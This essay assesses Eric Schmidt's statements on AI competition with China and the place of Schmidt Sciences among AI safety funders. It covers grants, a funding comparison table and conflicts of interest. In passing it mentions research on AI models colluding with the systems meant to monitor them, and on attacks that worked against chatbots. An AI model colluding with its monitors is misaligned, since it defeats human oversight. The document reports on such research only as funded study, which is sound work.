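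At a conference in San Francisco on 22 October, Schmidt said that China's lag in AI had shrunk from one or two years to about six months, and that most countries would end up using Chinese models. This comes from China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), a short item from a Chinese state newspaper, which also reports him saying that China is not America's enemy and that the two should cooperate. A state newspaper has reason to choose such quotes, but they match what he said in March. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his interview with Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager, gives the same six-month figure. By his own estimate, then, his 2017 prediction that China would catch up by 2020 and pull ahead by 2025 was wrong.

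His bombing scenario also involves a six-month gap. If he took that scenario literally, the current situation would already be dangerous. He may not, partly because, as he said at Harvard, China has concentrated more on putting AI into everyday products than on superintelligence. He has also grown skeptical of export restrictions as a way to keep China behind, and ZN.UA's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»* reports his view that they had failed to stop Beijing.

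After the November 2026 elections showed public hostility to AI, especially to data centers, Schmidt told Axios that the industry does "a terrible job of marketing our benefits" and talks about the negatives without the positives. TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* objects that millions of people have used chatbots, understand the benefits and are still unhappy. Schmidt's complaint is also odd because some of the most memorable negatives came from him.

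### Comparing the positions with the grants

Schmidt and the foundation he co-founded both treat loss of control as a real technical problem, and some of his specific concerns overlap with the foundation's work. He says nobody agrees on when AI becomes too dangerous, and forecasting misalignment is one of the aims of the program's 2026 agenda. In March 2026 he said he had "always been worried" about unpredictable effects when people combine agents from different vendors, and in June the foundation and its partners announced their call on multi-agent safety. Daniel Kang's grant on AI cyberattacks is relevant to the concern about terrorists discussed in the strategy paper.

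The overlap between Schmidt's concerns and the grants' topics doesn't show that he directs the grants. Many AI researchers share those concerns, and the first cohort was already studying interacting agents a year before his remark. A simpler explanation is that the program's scientific staff chose the topics.

The grants also differ from Schmidt's positions. The safety program's technical grants don't cover deterrence, export controls or military AI, while SCSP does the work on competitiveness. Some of the research money goes to other countries, which would be strange if the foundation regarded safety research as a national advantage. Bengio works in Montreal, the Alignment Project is international, and Schmidt Sciences has chosen AI2050 fellows in India and Singapore.

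The two efforts may be complementary. An AI system that escaped control in China would endanger Americans too, so someone who wants the United States to win still has reason to want Chinese developers to have good safety methods, which published research gives them. Better measurement would also help with the weakest part of Schmidt's position. Unplugging a system or deterring a rival's project makes sense only if somebody can recognize the dangerous threshold, and the grants pay for some of the science this requires.

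The less flattering interpretation is that Schmidt is speeding up the race whose risks his foundation pays others to study. He opposed the pause, calls for more electricity for data centers, and uses SCSP's platform to urge the country to win. The first cohort received $10 million, while Schmidt puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at about $50 billion, 5,000 times as much. Safety research funded at the cohort's level may not keep up with what companies build.

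But companies are spending that money for their own reasons and would spend most of it without him. How much he adds to the race depends on how far his advocacy changes government policy, which is hard to measure. The charge also fits some of his positions better than others. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against a bid for AI dominance, but his call to do whatever it takes to win sounds a lot like one. Mazarr would answer that the threats in the paper encourage racing too, by making each side more secretive and afraid.

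The grants look useful whichever country leads in AI, and it is reasonable to argue that they complement Schmidt's competition policy. But they don't cancel out the risks of that policy. If faster development leaves less time to solve the problems the grantees are working on, the grants only partly make up for it.

### Conflicts of interest

Criticism of Schmidt's conflicts of interest has mostly been about his influence in Washington, not the safety grants. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of two staff members at the White House science office, and that the office's general counsel had raised ethical concerns about its ties to Schmidt. Schmidt Futures replied that the office had long been short of money and that other organizations also helped to staff it. Outside funding for government posts is legal and fairly common, but it raises the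 concern that officials may be reluctant to displease a donor whose companies their decisions could affect.

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, without publicly disclosing the investments. The commission was recommending more federal spending on AI. His spokesperson said that he had followed all the rules. That may be true, but the rules didn't let the public see what he owned.

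Schmidt is now fairly open about some of his interests. He told Congress that the country would be 92 gigawatts short of power by 2030, and in March 2026 he mentioned that forecast together with the data center company he had started. At the same event he explained his enthusiasm for data centers in space by saying that he was part owner of a rocket company. According to InternetUA's summary, his priority is now to create capital for funding basic science, so he sees the business and the philanthropy as connected. These disclosures let listeners discount his advice, but he would still profit if governments followed it.

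Schmidt also has financial ties to frontier AI developers. Anthropic named him among the investors in its 2021 funding round, though he may no longer hold that stake, and much of his fortune comes from Google stock. A donor with money in these companies could in principle prefer safety research that doesn't embarrass them. The choice of grantees gives no sign of this, since Kolter's attacks had worked on Anthropic's and Google's chatbots.

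## Where Schmidt Sciences stands among AI safety funders

Before 2025, people who tracked AI safety funding mostly left the Schmidts out. A 2023 overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, added up grants from the main funds close to that movement. It counted only research on the dangers of advanced AI, such as human extinction, and excluded work on fairness, privacy or jobs. A January 2025 update put Open Philanthropy first, with about $46 million in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, second, with about $30 million. Neither version listed the Schmidts. They had pledged $125 million to AI2050 in 2022, but most of that would have fallen outside the overview's definition.

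The update did list one fund that Eric Schmidt had backed, but didn't mention him. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. OpenAI named Schmidt personally among the four philanthropic partners. The fund's page, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, now credits Schmidt Sciences, which didn't exist at the time. Neither source gives the size of the contribution. Schmidt had therefore committed money to AI safety 16 months before the foundation launched its own program.

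### Shares of the field

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, is the best current comparison of AI safety funders. The largest funder it lists, by far, is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

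| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | 12 |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2 |
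| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | 6 |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | 140 |

Schmidt Sciences' 27 grants made up about 1.8% of the money listed for 2025, and its expected giving is about 1.1% of the total for 2026. Its share falls even though its spending is expected to double, because the other funders' spending is growing faster. Coefficient's share is about 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026.

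The staff figures are less lopsided than they look. Coefficient's 75 includes a portion of its operations and communications staff, and only 43 people work on its AI grant teams. That is about $23 million per person in 2026, compared with $10 million at Schmidt Sciences. By this measure, the two people at Schmidt Sciences do not have an unusually heavy workload, though losing either of them would badly affect the team.

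### What the figures leave out

These shares are rough. The 2025 figure for Schmidt Sciences is the amount in its February launch announcement, and the bulletin's compiler estimated the 2026 figure because the foundation published no totals for its main calls.

The biggest known omission from 2025 is the second cohort, on reasoning models. Manifund counts 21 of these awards and leaves them out of 2025 because universities announced two of them in March 2026. But the call was in 2025, and at least one university describes its award as a 2025 award. Awards were capped and two are known to be below the cap, so the cohort can't have cost more than about $9.9 million. Adding that maximum would raise the foundation's 2025 share to about 3.5%, but some of the money would then have to come out of the 2026 estimate.

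AI2050 also pays for some safety research, though many of its fellows work on other things. If a quarter of its $18 million in 2025 fellowships went to safety, the share would rise from the original 1.8% to only about 2.5%. Counting all of the fellowship money would greatly overstate the share, at about 4.8%, or 6.4% with the second cohort included.

The joint funds are harder to correct for. UK AISI put the Alignment Project's total at £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, but Schmidt Sciences' contribution is not public. If it had supplied a tenth of that total in 2025, roughly $3.5 million, its share for the year would be about 0.6 percentage points higher.

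Some corrections would lower Schmidt Sciences' share. Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months but has no figure for 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million in grants that year, isn't in the table. Coefficient's public database also omits some of its AI grants. Including all of this would bring the share down to about 1.6%. Correcting for double counting would raise it, because some funders give through others, but Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture much.

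The estimate for 2026 could be further off. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may go to other dangers, such as pandemics. If a quarter did, the Schmidt share would still be only about 1.2%. Schmidt Sciences' own spending could change the estimate more. Four $5 million grants would use up the whole $20 million, and its calls allowed for larger ones. But even if it spent $50 million, its share would be under 3%.

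### How the funders work

Schmidt Sciences mostly finds its safety grantees through open calls aimed at academics, and doesn't accept unsolicited proposals between calls. Coefficient's staff usually look for grantees themselves, but Coefficient has open calls too. In September 2026, it invited founders to propose new AI safety organizations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

An open call can reach a professor whom nobody at the foundation has met, but it can fund only what people propose. A funder that seeks out grantees can decide that an organization should exist and find someone to start it. It can also concentrate its money. Coefficient's average listed grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, nearly five times the average in Schmidt Sciences' first cohort. In July 2026, Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million, sixteen times the total for that cohort.

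Schmidt Sciences argues that academics are "underleveraged" in AI safety research, that work on trustworthy AI is falling behind the pace of companies' releases, and that ambitious projects need sustained support in computing, staff and time. Its money may matter more in universities than its overall share of funding suggests. By March 2026, according to TDAI, Ohio State researchers had received about $592,000 in safety grants from Schmidt Sciences and more than $800,000 from Coefficient, for work on subjects such as AI models colluding with the systems meant to monitor them. Coefficient gave these researchers less than one and a half times as much as Schmidt Sciences did, although its total giving in 2025 was about 40 times larger. One university is weak evidence, but the pattern fits a funder that concentrates on academics.

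The foundation also funds a narrower range of work. Its safety program supports only technical research, while Coefficient also funds policy work at think tanks and training for people entering the field. One Coefficient grantee, ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. University grants usually help pay for doctoral students, so Schmidt Sciences also trains researchers as a by-product.

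SFF's approach differs even more from the Schmidts'. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Schmidt Sciences' safety program doesn't fund campaigns for such restrictions. That fits Eric Schmidt's opposition to a pause, but a foundation devoted to science probably wouldn't fund them anyway.

### The rest of the AI portfolio

Manifund also describes the foundation's other AI work as more focused on beneficial AI "in a broad sense" and on accelerating AI capabilities. Funding figures confirm the first part of that description. The pledges for AI2050 and for postdoctoral fellowships in AI for science total $273 million over several years, while the first two safety cohorts together cost at most about $20 million. Granted AI reports more than $11 million in grants for using AI in humanities research, slightly more than the first safety cohort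 cost.

Most of the foundation's science money speeds up fields such as chemistry or climate research without necessarily making frontier models more capable, but some of it is aimed at AI itself. According to TDAI, the foundation had four AI funding calls open in March 2026: two on safety, one on predicting how materials behave, and one offering $50,000 to $750,000 for alternatives to GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. Cheaper or more efficient hardware could let companies build stronger systems sooner. It could also make safety experiments more affordable for universities, but the companies would probably gain more.

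"Beneficial AI" fairly describes the portfolio, and "accelerating capabilities" accurately describes a smaller part of it. The portfolio's balance has also moved toward safety since 2025. In 2026, the main safety call offered individual grants of $5 million or more, while the hardware and materials calls offered at most $750,000 and $500,000 per grant.

### The case for more funders

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder of AI safety, is worried about its own dominance. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which it published, gives four reasons for others to join. First, Good Ventures turns down some promising opportunities, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Second, many organizations, especially in policy, need a mix of donors to be credible, and some want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor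 can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar. Third, new funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots. Fourth, the field as a whole gets too little money. Philanthropists gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates was 20 times what AI safety received in 2024.

Coefficient says that for these reasons it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety. That estimate is Coefficient's own and comes from an appeal for donors to take its advice. The admission about blind spots is more persuasive because it is against Coefficient's interest. Coefficient says it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable and was "playing catch-up" in 2025. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) had already been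 funding some of that work.

Schmidt Sciences helps with some of these problems. Its February 2025 cohort brought technical research new money from a different fortune than Coefficient's, in the year that Coefficient was catching up. It does little for policy groups, which most need varied donors. Some of them might not want Eric Schmidt's money, given the criticism of his influence in Washington.

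The foundation's judgment is also less independent of the rest of the field than its money is. Three of the five advisers to its safety program have ties to other funders: JueYan Zhang runs AISTOF, Ajeya Cotra worked for years at Open Philanthropy, and Percy Liang received Coefficient's support for Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability. Some overlap is hard to avoid because there are few experts to choose from. But if Coefficient has overlooked an important line of research, advisers from the same circles may have overlooked it too.

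Schmidt Sciences is one of several funders of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group co-founded by Adam Gleave, whose work the foundation's 2026 agenda cites. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the group obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. It named five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to start a technical governance team, which would develop ways to verify companies' safety claims. It said that varied funding would help it stay independent and survive the loss of any one donor.

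The five supporters do have some ties to one another, however. Coefficient has funded CSET, and both Schmidt and Tallinn gave to the AI Safety Fund, as did four AI companies. FAR.AI didn't publish how much each supporter committed. If the Schmidt money was a typical grant from the safety program's first cohort, it was a small part of the $30 million. It could still be more useful than its size suggests, since a group with a donor for its technical research can spend more of its unrestricted money on governance.

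The field's reliance on money from the technology industry is a larger limit on its independence. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is therefore coming to depend on those companies' valuations. The same concern applies to the Schmidts, whose fortune comes largely from Google. Their funding reduces the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna but leaves it almost as dependent on the success of AI companies.

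Other funders have tried to reduce this conflict. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, they donate their stakes to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they don't profit from the policies their grantees support. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The Schmidts' Google fortune and Eric Schmidt's AI investments would make it hard for Schmidt Sciences to follow a strict version of either rule.

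### Outside opinions of the foundation

Few named commentators seem to have assessed Schmidt Sciences as a safety funder. Zico Kolter told Carnegie Mellon University that his team was "thrilled" to work with it, but he was announcing his own grant. The closest thing to an independent verdict is Manifund's remark about the wider portfolio, though Manifund also funds work in the same field. In that remark, Manifund doesn't say whether the foundation chooses good safety projects.

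The program's small size may explain part of the silence. Researchers who hope for a grant also have little reason to criticize a possible funder in public. A fair assessment would need to compare what the grantees discovered with what they would have done without the money, and nobody has published such a comparison.
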